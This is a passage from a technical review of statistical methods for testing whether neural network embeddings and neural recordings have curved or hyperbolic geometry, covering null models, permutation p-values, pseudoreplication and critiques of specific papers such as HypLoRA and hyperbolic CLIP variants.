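where Ric is the surface's Ricci curvature in the direction from x to y.

Dividing by δ² is essential because curvature has only a small effect on κ. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, Ric is 1, so with δ = 0.2 curvature contributes only 0.2²/8 = 0.005 to κ. The tree-like value of −1.6 is more than 300 times as large in magnitude.

If ε and δ are equal, the proof requires the average number of neighbours to grow faster than n^(2/3). The theorem gives only a growth rate, but for scale, n^(2/3) is about 460 for 10,000 points. Keeping k at 10 while adding data doesn't meet this condition. The ten nearest neighbours move closer together, and any smooth surface looks flat at a small enough scale, so a sphere, a plane and a hyperbolic surface would approach the same values of κ as random points in flat space.

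The conditions are stricter when all links have the same length, as in HELM. Van der Hoorn and colleagues proved convergence for such graphs only in two dimensions and when δ spans many links. They state that the standard version, which uses only immediate neighbours, can't converge in sparse graphs of this kind. *Ollivier curvature of random geometric graphs converges to Ricci curvature* (2020) adds that one must first estimate the linking radius if the graph data don't include it.

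García Trillos and Weber (2023), in *Continuum Limits of Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on data clouds*, give an error bound for finite samples. For a surface of m dimensions with m at least 2, the error in κ/ε² is at most a constant times

ε + log(n)^p / (n^(1/m) ε³)

where p depends on m. To make the second term small, n has to be much larger than (1/ε)^(3m). With ε = 0.5, in units where the surface's radius of curvature is about 1, this threshold is 64 points in two dimensions but about a billion in ten. In 18 dimensions, roughly the ID of VGG-16's last hidden layer, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶. Fewer points may be enough in practice, because the bound gives a sufficient condition. In van der Hoorn and colleagues' simulations, convergence extended well beyond the range of their proof, but the surfaces were two-dimensional and the links had their true lengths.

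Activation datasets usually don't include distances along the underlying surface, and García Trillos and Weber show that straight-line distances aren't accurate enough to replace them. For two points 0.2 apart along the surface of a sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance is about 0.0003 shorter, while curvature changes the transport cost by 0.001. Both quantities shrink with the cube of the distance, so the error stays at about a third of the curvature effect however close the points are. Researchers can correct for it by first estimating how the surface bends in the surrounding space, but that requires many closely spaced points.

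The theorem also assumes independent, evenly spread points on a smooth surface without edges. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, and common words can crowd some regions. Nearest-neighbour graphs also differ from the fixed-radius graphs in these theorems. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that hubs appear when each point is linked to its k nearest neighbours, but not when points in the same data are linked to all others within a fixed radius.

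### A fair comparison

A basic test of a result like HELM's is to compare the embeddings' graph with one built from a Gaussian cloud that has the same covariance. Both graphs need the same number of points, k, distance measure and rule for keeping links. Repeating the comparison for several values of k would show whether the result depends on k.

Researchers should also compare the hubs in the two graphs. Uneven vector lengths can give real data more hubs than a Gaussian cloud, and a surrogate with matched lengths would help account for this.

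Local dimension is harder to match. In VGG-16, the real data had a much lower intrinsic dimension (ID) than the Gaussian with the same covariance. The real points would therefore tend to share more neighbours and have a higher κ, even if they lay on a flat sheet. A second baseline could use points spread evenly over a flat space with the same ID as the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere and a hyperbolic surface could serve as positive controls. Van der Hoorn and colleagues' simulations, which compared a sphere, a flat torus and a surface of constant negative curvature, are a model for this.

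A common shortcut in network science is to rewire the real graph by repeatedly replacing two randomly chosen links, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Each point keeps its number of neighbours, but most triangles are destroyed. Among 10,000 points with ten neighbours each, the probability that two neighbours of a point are linked falls to about 0.001, compared with 0.59 for points on a flat sheet. The rewired graph would have a κ close to −1.6, so the flat sheet would seem positively curved by comparison. Any low-dimensional cloud would differ from this baseline in the same way, because nearby points in a low-dimensional space share neighbours whether or not the space is curved.

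## Comparing flat, spherical and hyperbolic fits

Researchers can also place the data in flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces and see which one reproduces the distances best. The flat fit is an inadequate baseline on its own, because a hyperbolic model with adjustable curvature can match anything the flat model does and so can fit better even when the data have no curvature.

### Why the curved model can't lose

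A hyperbolic space has curvature −c, and it becomes flatter as c approaches zero. If the two short sides of a right-angled triangle have length 1, the long side is 1.513 when c is 1, 1.415 when c is 0.01, and 1.414 in flat space. A researcher can therefore match the flat model's distances as closely as they like by choosing a small enough c. If any larger c reduces the error slightly, perhaps by fitting noise, the hyperbolic model fits better than the flat one. The same applies to a sphere, which becomes flatter as its radius grows.

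Curvature can also make up for a missing dimension. Suppose four points are all 1 apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. They fit perfectly in flat three-dimensional space, but in a plane the best fit is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21. On the surface of a sphere of the right size, they fit perfectly. In a strongly curved hyperbolic plane, a square can have sides of 0.98 and diagonals of 1.05, and stronger curvature brings both closer to 1. Both curved surfaces therefore fit the distances better than the plane does, even though the data are flat in three dimensions.

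Straight-line distances between activations always fit perfectly in a flat space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A hyperbolic model can therefore fit better than a flat one only when both have too few dimensions for a perfect flat fit. A better hyperbolic fit may then show that the model compresses the data well, but it doesn't show that the data are curved.

### How often flat data give the same margin

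Since the hyperbolic model nearly always wins by some amount, the useful comparison is with the amount by which it wins on flat data.

1. Fit the flat and hyperbolic models with the same number of dimensions, and record the difference in error.
2. Simulate a dataset from the fitted flat model, adding noise with the same size and pattern as the errors that the flat model left.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data, using the same starting points, stopping rule and range of curvatures as before.
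4. Repeat the last two steps many times and count how often the hyperbolic model wins by at least the original margin.

If the hyperbolic model reduced the error by 8% on the real data, and by at least 8% in 300 of 1,000 simulations, the result is weak evidence of curvature. Hyperbolic models can be hard to fit, so it helps to start one of the fits from the flat solution with a tiny c. Otherwise a poor search could leave the hyperbolic model with a larger error than the flat model, even though it can match the flat fit almost exactly.

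The simulated data also need enough dimensions. If a two-dimensional model leaves large errors because the data have twenty dimensions, treating those errors as random noise gives the wrong baseline. For activations, it is better to sample from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and fit both two-dimensional models to the samples.

Another option is to hide some of the distances, fit both models to the rest, and compare their predictions for the hidden ones. Fitting the noise in the visible distances then gives no advantage. A curved model can still predict better just because the flat model has too few dimensions, since this affects the hidden distances too, so one should also try flat models with more dimensions.

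The models should have equal numbers of parameters. For 100 points in a plane, the flat model has 200 coordinates, but three of these only shift or rotate the whole arrangement, which leaves 197 that affect the distances. The hyperbolic plane has the same 197 plus the curvature. To make the counts equal, a researcher can fix the curvature before seeing the data or give the flat model an extra parameter, such as an exponent applied to every distance. With an exponent of 2 and enough dimensions, the flat model can fit any tree perfectly, because path lengths in a tree are exactly the squares of straight-line distances in a flat space with one dimension per branch.

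### Three distances from the same neurons

The choice of distance can therefore determine which geometry fits, as it can with place cells. These neurons, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience*, Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2023) found that field sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many small fields and a few large ones.

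*Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (Wu, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with this property. Each neuron's firing rate follows a bell curve around the centre of its field. To measure the distance between two locations, the model multiplies each neuron's firing rates at the two locations, sums the products across neurons to get an overlap, and takes the negative logarithm of that overlap.

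Suppose first that all the fields have the same width σ and cover the room evenly. Two locations r apart then have an overlap of exp(−r²/4σ²), scaled so that a location's overlap with itself is 1. The table compares three distances for the corners of a square with sides of 10σ.

| Distance between two locations | Side | Diagonal | δ_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the firing patterns, scaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
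| Square root of minus the log overlap | 5 | 7.07 | 0.586 |
| Minus the log overlap | 25 | 50 | 1 |

The neurons and locations are the same in every row, but δ_rel covers its whole range. The square root recovers the room's flat geometry, while straight-line distance gives zero because locations this far apart share almost no active neurons, so all four patterns are equally different from one another.

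Wu and colleagues use minus the log overlap, and they lower δ by varying the field widths. For a single neuron with its field centred at s, the distance between locations a and b is

|a − s|²/2σ² + |b − s|²/2σ²

Each location adds its own fixed amount to its distance from any other, as in a star whose arms have different lengths, so δ is zero for any four locations. The proof for a whole population starts with the neuron that has the widest field and bounds how much the other neurons can change the distances it produces. Where this works, the result is close to a star and has no hierarchy.

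The proof also requires the widest field to span a fixed fraction of the room, which becomes unlikely in large rooms. If 10,000 neurons have fields in a room 100 times as wide as the average field, the widest field will typically span only a tenth of the room, and this fraction keeps falling as the room and the population grow together. The evidence for larger rooms therefore comes from simulations, where δ stayed low as the room grew if the field widths followed an exponential or log-normal distribution. It rose considerably if the widths were constant or uniformly distributed with the same average.

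Part of the reason is clear in a very dense population, where exponential widths make the negative log overlap grow roughly as r^(2/3) over long distances, instead of as r². For the corners of a large square, this lowers δ_rel from 1 to about 0.41, although the room is equally flat in both cases.

Wu and colleagues' theorem is about a model in which they chose both the widths and the distance. It offers a possible explanation for hyperbolic-looking data, but it can't establish which geometry real place cells use. It therefore doesn't support the claim in their conference slides to have proved that place cells form hyperbolic maps.

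### Counting holes instead of fitting distances

All three distances in the table rank the pairs of locations in the same order. Betti curves depend only on this ranking, so they would be the same for all three. The computation starts with unlinked points and links the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on. It fills in any group of points that are all linked to one another, so that three points become a solid triangle and four a solid tetrahedron. After each link, it counts the separate pieces (β₀), the loops around unfilled areas (β₁) and the enclosed hollows (β₂). The curves plot these counts against the fraction of pairs linked.

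For a square, the first four links are the sides, which form a loop. The fifth is a diagonal, which fills both halves and removes the loop. A tree never produces such a loop, because both diagonals would have to be longer than all four sides. One of the three sums of distances would then be larger than the other two, which is impossible in a tree. Few loops therefore suggest a tree-like shape, though a star has none either.

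*Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations* (Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to neuroscience and showed that Betti curves can distinguish the distances between random points in flat space from a table of independent random numbers. Later studies added hyperbolic spaces to the comparison. Zhou, Smith and Sharpee (2018) used a similar analysis in *Hyperbolic geometry of the olfactory space* to argue for a hyperbolic map of odours, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for the dissimilarities between place cells.

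Caputi, Pidnebesna and Hlinka (2024), in *Integral Betti signature confirms the hyperbolic geometry*, tested how well the method separates the three geometries. They scattered 90 points in 400-dimensional spaces and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which they call an integral Betti signature. Tables of random numbers had the most holes, followed by spheres, flat cubes and hyperbolic spaces.

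However, their hyperbolic points had almost no loops when the region containing them was small. A region of radius 0.01 in a space of curvature −1 is flat to within about 0.002%, so its curvature can't be the cause. The cause may be variation in the points' distances from the centre. These distances are all equal on a sphere, and their squares vary by about 4.5% in a 400-dimensional cube. If they varied much more than this for the hyperbolic points, the distance between two points would depend mainly on how far each one is from the centre, as in a star graph. Someone could test this by scattering points in flat space at the same distances from the centre as the hyperbolic ones.

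### Correlations always fit on a sphere

Caputi and colleagues also generated 90 series of Gaussian noise, each with 400 values, and computed the correlation between every pair. The Betti curves of these correlations almost exactly overlapped those of points on a sphere. A researcher who compared the correlations only with the three geometries would conclude that the noise had spherical geometry.

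Computing a correlation subtracts each series' mean and scales the series to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their points. As the series get longer, the curves approach those of random numbers. This may explain why Giusti and colleagues, who used 10,000 samples, found that correlations of independent data looked random.

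Every table of correlations fits perfectly on a sphere, whatever its Betti curves look like, which limits what a hyperbolic signature can mean. If the curves resemble those of a hyperbolic space, we learn that the points are unevenly arranged on the sphere, and we need another explanation for the unevenness.

Caputi and colleagues found signatures between those of flat and small hyperbolic regions for brain scans, air temperatures and share prices, with share prices closest to the hyperbolic ones. But they obtained similar signatures from grouped noise, which they made by copying a few noise series until they had 90 and adding a little noise to each copy. With one original series, the signature was close to that of flat space, and it moved towards the hyperbolic ones as the number of originals increased to about five. Brain regions, neighbouring weather stations and companies in the same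 industry could easily form such groups. Caputi and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could produce a false hyperbolic result, so the word "confirms" in their title is too strong.

A Gaussian surrogate with matched covariance has the same correlations as the data, and therefore the same Betti curves apart from sampling error, so it can't settle this. A useful null model has to preserve less of the data's structure. For example, it could preserve the number and size of the groups but place them at random on the sphere.

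### Hyperbolic models that stay nearly flat

Some developers build hyperbolic geometry into a network instead of looking for it afterwards. MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP are vision-language models that place images and captions in a hyperbolic space. General concepts such as "animal" are meant to lie near the origin and specific ones farther out. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined whether the trained models use this geometry.

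Their main measure is √c·ρ, where ρ is the length of an embedding's position vector, leaving out the extra coordinate that the model computes from the others. Neither c nor ρ is enough alone, because even a strongly curved space looks flat at small distances. If a point lies at distance r from the origin, then √c·ρ = sinh(√c·r). A circle through that point is longer than a flat circle of the same radius by a factor of

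√c·ρ / arsinh(√c·ρ)

The excess is 0.7% when √c·ρ is 0.2, 10% when it is about 0.84, and 13.5% when it is 1. In seven released models, the average √c·ρ for images and text ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. The largest value for any image was 0.37, where the excess is 2.2%. In two of the models, the typical hyperbolic distance between embeddings differed from the flat distance by only 0.1% to 0.2%. A flat model would behave almost identically at these distances, so any advantage over ordinary flat models probably comes from something other than curvature.

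The developers had prevented c from falling below 0.1, which might have kept the models from reaching a better curvature. Kim and colleagues trained new models with this limit lowered to 0.001. In HyCoCLIP, c fell to 0.009, but the vectors became about three times longer, so √c·ρ hardly changed (0.202 to 0.195). The fitted curvature can therefore change more than tenfold while the geometry stays almost the same. In MERU, √c·ρ fell from 0.297 to 0.178. Performance changed only modestly.

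Part of the pressure towards low curvature came from a training term meant to teach hierarchy. The term gives each general concept a cone and penalises specific concepts that fall outside it. Lowering √c·ρ widens the cones, and at 0.2 they reach their maximum half-angle of 90°. The model can thus reduce the penalty without learning which concepts belong together. In runs without the term, c still fell to the 0.1 limit, but about 2,600 to 2,800 steps later. In these runs, √c·ρ briefly reached about 1.6 to 1.7, a clearly curved regime, before shrinking.

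Kim and colleagues also tested whether specific concepts lie farther from the origin than their parent categories, comparing 100 real parent–child pairs with random pairings of the same concepts. None of the released hyperbolic models did detectably better on the real pairs than on the random ones. The test could have missed a weaker hierarchy, because it would reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 13.5 percentage points. A separate test found a small difference in vector length between general and specific concepts in MERU. The training experiments covered only one family of training methods, so other hyperbolic models might behave differently.

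One result suggests that some of the performance comes from training on labelled regions within images. In searches for broad categories, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP had an average precision of 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for MERU and an ordinary flat model, CLIP. MERU is hyperbolic but did no better than CLIP. Of the four models, only HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP learned from labelled regions. This difference fits the results better than hyperbolic geometry does, though Kim and colleagues didn't isolate it from other differences in training.

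### HypLoRA and a flat control

Menglin Yang and colleagues report larger gains from HypLoRA, the fine-tuning method they based on the low δ_rel values they found for token embeddings. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrix W and trains two small added matrices, A and B, so an input x gives Wx + BAx. HypLoRA maps x into hyperbolic space, applies A and B there, and maps the result back before adding it to Wx.

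The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. DoRA is a flat variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0% | not available | 51.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
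| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 82.5% | 88.3% |

HypLoRA also beat LoRA by 1.8 to 4 points on average in common-sense tests. The gains on the newer models are too large to dismiss, but those on the older ones are fragile. An earlier study's LoRA result of 44.6% for LLaMA-7B is slightly better than HypLoRA's, and DoRA comes within 0.2 points of HypLoRA on Gemma-7B.

HypLoRA also has a curvature setting, K, and the researchers tried two starting values for it. On Gemma3-4B, accuracy was 77.8% when K started at 0.5 and 75.8% when it started at 1. Both results beat LoRA, but about half of the larger gain depends on the starting value. A fair comparison would also give LoRA an extra setting to tune.

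The comparisons don't show whether hyperbolic geometry is responsible, because HypLoRA also adds a nonlinear operation. According to Yang and colleagues' own analysis, for short vectors the added term is approximately

BAx × (1 + |x|²/6K)

With the maps they analyse, the hyperbolic steps change only the length of BAx for given A and B, not its direction. The steps multiply this length by approximately the same stretching factor that Kim and colleagues measured. With K = 0.5, the factor would be about 1.04 for the embeddings of common words in LLaMA3-8B and 1.11 for the longer embeddings of specific words. These figures are only illustrative, because HypLoRA acts inside every layer, where vector lengths differ from those of the embeddings.

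A flat control could multiply BAx by 1 + a|x|² and learn a during training. A positive a imitates hyperbolic space, whose maps stretch long vectors, while a negative a imitates a sphere, whose maps shrink them. If the control performed as well as HypLoRA with a negative a, or with a close to zero, negative curvature would not be the reason for the gains. If it needed a positive a to match HypLoRA, the benefit would come from making larger changes to longer vectors, which wouldn't show that the embeddings form a hierarchy.

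The same experiment needs to tune LoRA's learning rate. Many language models normalise their vectors before the layers that HypLoRA modifies, so the vectors may vary little in length. The multiplier would then be nearly constant, and HypLoRA would mostly make larger updates. A higher learning rate or a fixed multiplier might give LoRA the same gain.

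## Turning baseline values into a statistical test

A single surrogate gives one value to compare with the real one. To test whether chance alone could explain the difference, a researcher needs many surrogates and a correct count of the independent observations.

### One layer and 999 surrogates

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs 500 unrelated sentences through a language model and records the last token's vector at a layer chosen in advance. Over 100,000 random quadruples, the average relative δ (2δ_avg/D_avg) is 0.124. The researcher then makes 999 Gaussian surrogates with matched covariance and measures them the same way. The surrogate values have a mean of 0.130 and a standard deviation of 0.002, and two of them are 0.124 or lower.

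If b of the m surrogates are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1) = (2 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.003

If the real cloud is also Gaussian, it is one of 1,000 interchangeable clouds, so its δ is equally likely to have any rank among them and has a 3/1,000 chance of being one of the three lowest. This probability is exact for surrogates made by mixing the real points with a random rotation, and approximate for those drawn from an estimated covariance. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the added 1 as counting the original data among the random arrangements.

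*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1 produces too many false positives. With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, using b/m as the p-value gives a false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The p-value can also be exactly zero. In the paper's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

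The p-value of 0.003 counts only surrogates with a low δ, which is valid only if the researcher decided beforehand to look for tree-like structure. If a high δ would also have counted as a finding, the researcher should double the p-value to 0.006.

The test result also needs an effect size. The real δ is 0.006, or 4.6%, below the surrogate mean. This gap is three standard deviations, but the number of standard deviations would grow with more sentences even if the gap stayed at 4.6%. The layer is probably not Gaussian, but it is only slightly more tree-like than a Gaussian cloud, and a few clusters could account for the difference.

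### Why quadruples aren't independent observations

The 500 sentences contain about 2.6 billion quadruples. A rank-sum test checks whether the values in one list tend to rank higher than those in another. Using it to compare δ values from many of these quadruples with δ values from a single surrogate can give a tiny p-value even when there is no real effect.

Suppose we compare two of the surrogates, whose average δ values are 0.130 and 0.128. Both come from the same null model, so the difference is due to chance. The standard deviation of δ across single quadruples is about 80% of the mean, so a rank-sum test on 10,000 quadruples from each surrogate would typically give a p-value of about 0.25. With 100,000 quadruples from each, the p-value would be about 0.0003, and with a million, about 10⁻²⁹.

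Sampling more quadruples measures these two clouds more precisely, but estimating how much random clouds differ from one another requires more surrogates. Khan and colleagues' rank-sum comparisons of DNA embeddings don't account for this variation, because each compares many δ values from one set of embeddings with many from one Gaussian cloud.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) defines it as treating data points as independent when they outnumber the genuine replicates. It is common in biology. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) reports it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected cases in another 36%.

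### Tokens from the same prompt

Tokens from one prompt can cause the same problem because they share a topic and a context. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers a similar case, in which a language model answers several questions about each passage of text. It recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each passage as one observation if the scores on its questions are perfectly correlated, and each question as a separate observation if the scores are uncorrelated.

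A standard approximation covers the cases in between. If n tokens come from prompts of g tokens each, and tokens in the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With 50 prompts of 40 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 tokens are worth about 227. The formula is only a rough guide for δ, but it shows why surrogates made of 2,000 independent points would vary too little and make the p-value too small.

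The simplest solution is to use one token per prompt, as in the invented example. A researcher who wants to study the cloud of tokens within each prompt can instead compute one δ per prompt and subtract the mean δ of that prompt's surrogates. This gives 50 differences for 50 prompts. If the prompts come from a few templates, these differences aren't independent either, and the template may be the better unit of analysis.

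### Searching through layers

Suppose the researcher had measured 33 layers and reported the one with the lowest δ relative to its surrogates. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 82% even with purely Gaussian data. Dividing the threshold by 33 would prevent this, but is too strict when neighbouring layers have similar vectors. A better method is to repeat the search on the surrogates.

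1. Make each surrogate dataset by applying the same random mixture of inputs at every layer, which also preserves the correlations between layers.
2. At each layer, calculate how many standard deviations the real δ lies below the surrogate mean, and record the largest result over all layers.
3. Do the same for each surrogate dataset, and record its largest result.
4. Count the surrogate datasets whose largest result is at least as large as the real one, and use (b + 1)/(m + 1).

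In the invented example, the real result was 3 standard deviations. If 20 of the 999 surrogate datasets reach that value at some layer, the p-value is 0.021 instead of 0.003. A researcher who tries several neighbourhood sizes or distance measures should include those choices in the search too.

### Differences between training runs

Surrogates show how much δ varies with the choice of inputs, but not how much it varies between training runs. For a claim about the effect of training, each training run is one observation.

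Suppose a researcher trains five networks and compares each with its own initial weights, after subtracting the surrogate mean from both. If training had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all five are negative is 1/32, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031. The minimum rises to 0.125 with three networks and 0.5 with one. A control with a single initialisation, like the one in the hyperbolicity atlas, therefore can't establish the effect of training in general, however many prompts it includes.

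The atlas reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for differences between six models of similar size. Its 818,904 values come from only 2,748 prompts, measured at 298 layers across ten models. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues found a lower final-layer value in the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B than in the base model for all 50 programming prompts. If each prompt were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the values didn't exceed the mathematical ceiling, these results would only show that particular trained models differ consistently. Attributing the difference to training on code would require training several models with and without code.

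### Positive controls and power

If the test doesn't reject the flat null, the data may be flat or the test may be too weak. To distinguish these, researchers need to know the test's power, which is how often it detects curvature when it is present.

Researchers can estimate the test's power with positive controls, which are synthetic datasets with known structure that match the real data in number of points, participation ratio (PR) and noise. For a tree, they can give each branch a step in its own random direction and represent each node by the sum of the steps leading to it. For a sphere, they can scatter points over its surface. Points from a hyperbolic space must be embedded in flat space, with some distortion, to resemble activations. The researchers then run the whole test, including new surrogates, on perhaps 200 such datasets. If the test rejects the null for 180 of them, failing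 to reject it for the real data is good evidence against structure of that kind and strength. The same result would be only weak evidence if the test rejected the null for 30 of the 200.

A positive control, meaning data known to be curved, can show that a statistic is unsuitable. Suppose points are spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, so their PR is 20. All the vectors have the same length, so the straight-line distances between points vary less than in a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. But differences in vector length mostly cancel in δ, so to a first approximation the average relative δ is 0.13 for both. A test based on δ could therefore easily miss the sphere's curvature.

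Khan and colleagues checked their δ calculation on random trees, where it gave zero, and on samples from hyperbolic and spherical spaces. These checks are useful for testing the code, but they used distances along the branches or within each curved space, so they don't show how often a test on straight-line distances would detect a tree or a hyperbolic surface.

Flat controls are just as important, because a test against a single Gaussian may also reject the null for flat clusters. The test could have the intended 5% false positive rate for non-Gaussian structure but a rate close to 100% for curvature.

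Wang and Smith (2025), in *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models*, provide a precedent from network science. They simulated networks whose nodes lie in a flat or hyperbolic plane, with nearby nodes more likely to be linked. They fitted both geometries to the shortest-path distances and recorded the difference in error. One test compares this difference with the differences for networks with the same number of links placed at random. The other compares it with the differences for networks simulated from a flat model fitted to the data. Both tests detected the true geometry better than choosing the fit with the smaller error.

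The random-link test provides weak evidence for hyperbolic geometry, because a flat network also differs from randomly placed links. The flat-model test addresses the question more directly, but it draws a separate distance for each pair of nodes, so the distances may not fit any arrangement of points in a plane. In the random-link test, Wang and Smith prefer flat geometry whenever they can't reject the null, which is reasonable only if the test has high power. Their formula for the flat-model test divides by the number of simulations without adding 1, so it can give a p-value of zero.

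An alternative is to estimate the curvature itself, with a margin of error. *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Local Latent Network Curvature* (2022) develops such an estimator for networks and other tables of distances and uses it to test whether curvature is the same throughout a space. A narrow confidence interval around zero would be better evidence of flatness than a large p-value.

### Changing the number of inputs

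Repeating the test with different numbers of inputs, and surrogates of matching size, can separate a stable difference from an effect of small samples.

In the invented example, the surrogates' standard deviation would be about 0.004 with 125 sentences and 0.001 with 2,000. If the real δ stayed 0.006 below the surrogate mean, it would go from 1.5 standard deviations below the mean to 6. The p-value would fall sharply even though the layer was no more tree-like, so it is better to track the difference itself as inputs are added. If the difference shrinks towards zero, that suggests a small-sample effect, while a stable difference suggests a property of the distribution, though not necessarily curvature.

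For methods that fit a curved surface to each point's neighbours, the way the estimate changes as the neighbours get closer can help identify noise. At a distance r from a point, a surface with curvature κ rises about κr²/2 above the flat surface that touches it there. Noise of size η can look like the same rise, which gives an apparent curvature of about 2η/r². Halving the distance to the neighbours quadruples this false curvature, whereas the estimate for a smooth curved surface levels off.

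When the intrinsic dimension is high, adding data does little to bring neighbouring points closer together. Halving the distance between neighbours takes about 4 times as many points in two dimensions, but about 262,000 times as many in 18 dimensions, which is roughly the intrinsic dimension of VGG-16's last hidden layer. Doubling such a dataset is therefore a weak test of whether a curvature estimate is stable. Adding slightly altered copies of each input is a more practical way to bring points closer together.

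### Testing whether token embeddings are smooth

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests each token in four language models. The null hypothesis is that the embeddings near the token lie on a smooth surface that bends only gently.

For each token, the test counts the other tokens within a distance r and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, the count grows roughly as rᵈ, so the plot is a straight line with slope d. In GPT2, the slope for the token "#" is about 53. If the slope changes significantly, at a threshold of 0.001, the test rejects the hypothesis that the neighbourhood is a manifold, which here means a smooth surface without edges.

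They also test a looser hypothesis, called a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall with distance. In a long, narrow strip, for example, the count grows as r² near a point but only as r beyond the strip's width. They also reject this hypothesis if the slope rises. The slope could rise on a thread attached to a solid ball, where the count would grow as r along the thread and then much faster once the radius reached the ball.

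| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The last column gives the number of rejections a well-calibrated test would produce by chance at a threshold of 0.001. The manifold rejections are close to these numbers. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, nearly all the rejections are meaningful, but if it covers only the tests on each token, most could be due to chance. Even then, the smallest p-values would survive a correction for vocabulary size, leaving rejections for two tokens in GPT2, three in Llemma7B and one in each of the other models.

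Even a meaningful rejection may not indicate curvature. The neighbourhood may contain a singularity, a place that isn't smooth at any magnification, such as a sharp point or the join between the thread and the ball. A smooth surface can also fail the test if it bends too sharply. The theory applies only at distances below the surface's reach, the distance within which every point in the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the surface. For a circle, the reach is the radius. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the surface may be smooth but highly curved.

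That curvature can be entirely extrinsic. A tightly rolled sheet of paper has no singularity and no intrinsic curvature, but the slope still rises because a small ball around a point contains part of one layer, while a larger ball also reaches the layers above and below. Uneven density can also change the slope, for instance when a token in a sparse region lies near a dense cluster. Running the test on flat clusters with the same number of points would show how often this happens.

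Robinson and colleagues also stress that failing to reject the null is uninformative, so the other 99.9% of tokens aren't known to lie on smooth surfaces. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens produce less stable responses, but testing this needs a separate experiment, which they leave to future work.

### Correcting similarity scores between models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image and text models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence for convergence depends on the lack of baselines.

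Width and depth can both inflate similarity scores between unrelated models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in another, but unrelated models get higher scores as their number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs to search, which raises the best score expected by chance.

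Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems by shuffling which image goes with which caption. They applied the same shuffle at every layer, found the best-matching pair of layers again, and repeated this to get a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. A perfect match still scores 1. In tests on synthetic data, the false positive rate stayed at or below 5% when the data were unrelated, and the method detected shared structure more often when that structure was stronger. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

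They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based on how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

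In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important contrast is between neighbours and distances, not between local and global structure. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, this global measure also showed convergence, and it correlated at 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened. A stricter requirement inevitably lowers scores, so the flatter trend is the better evidence for their argument.

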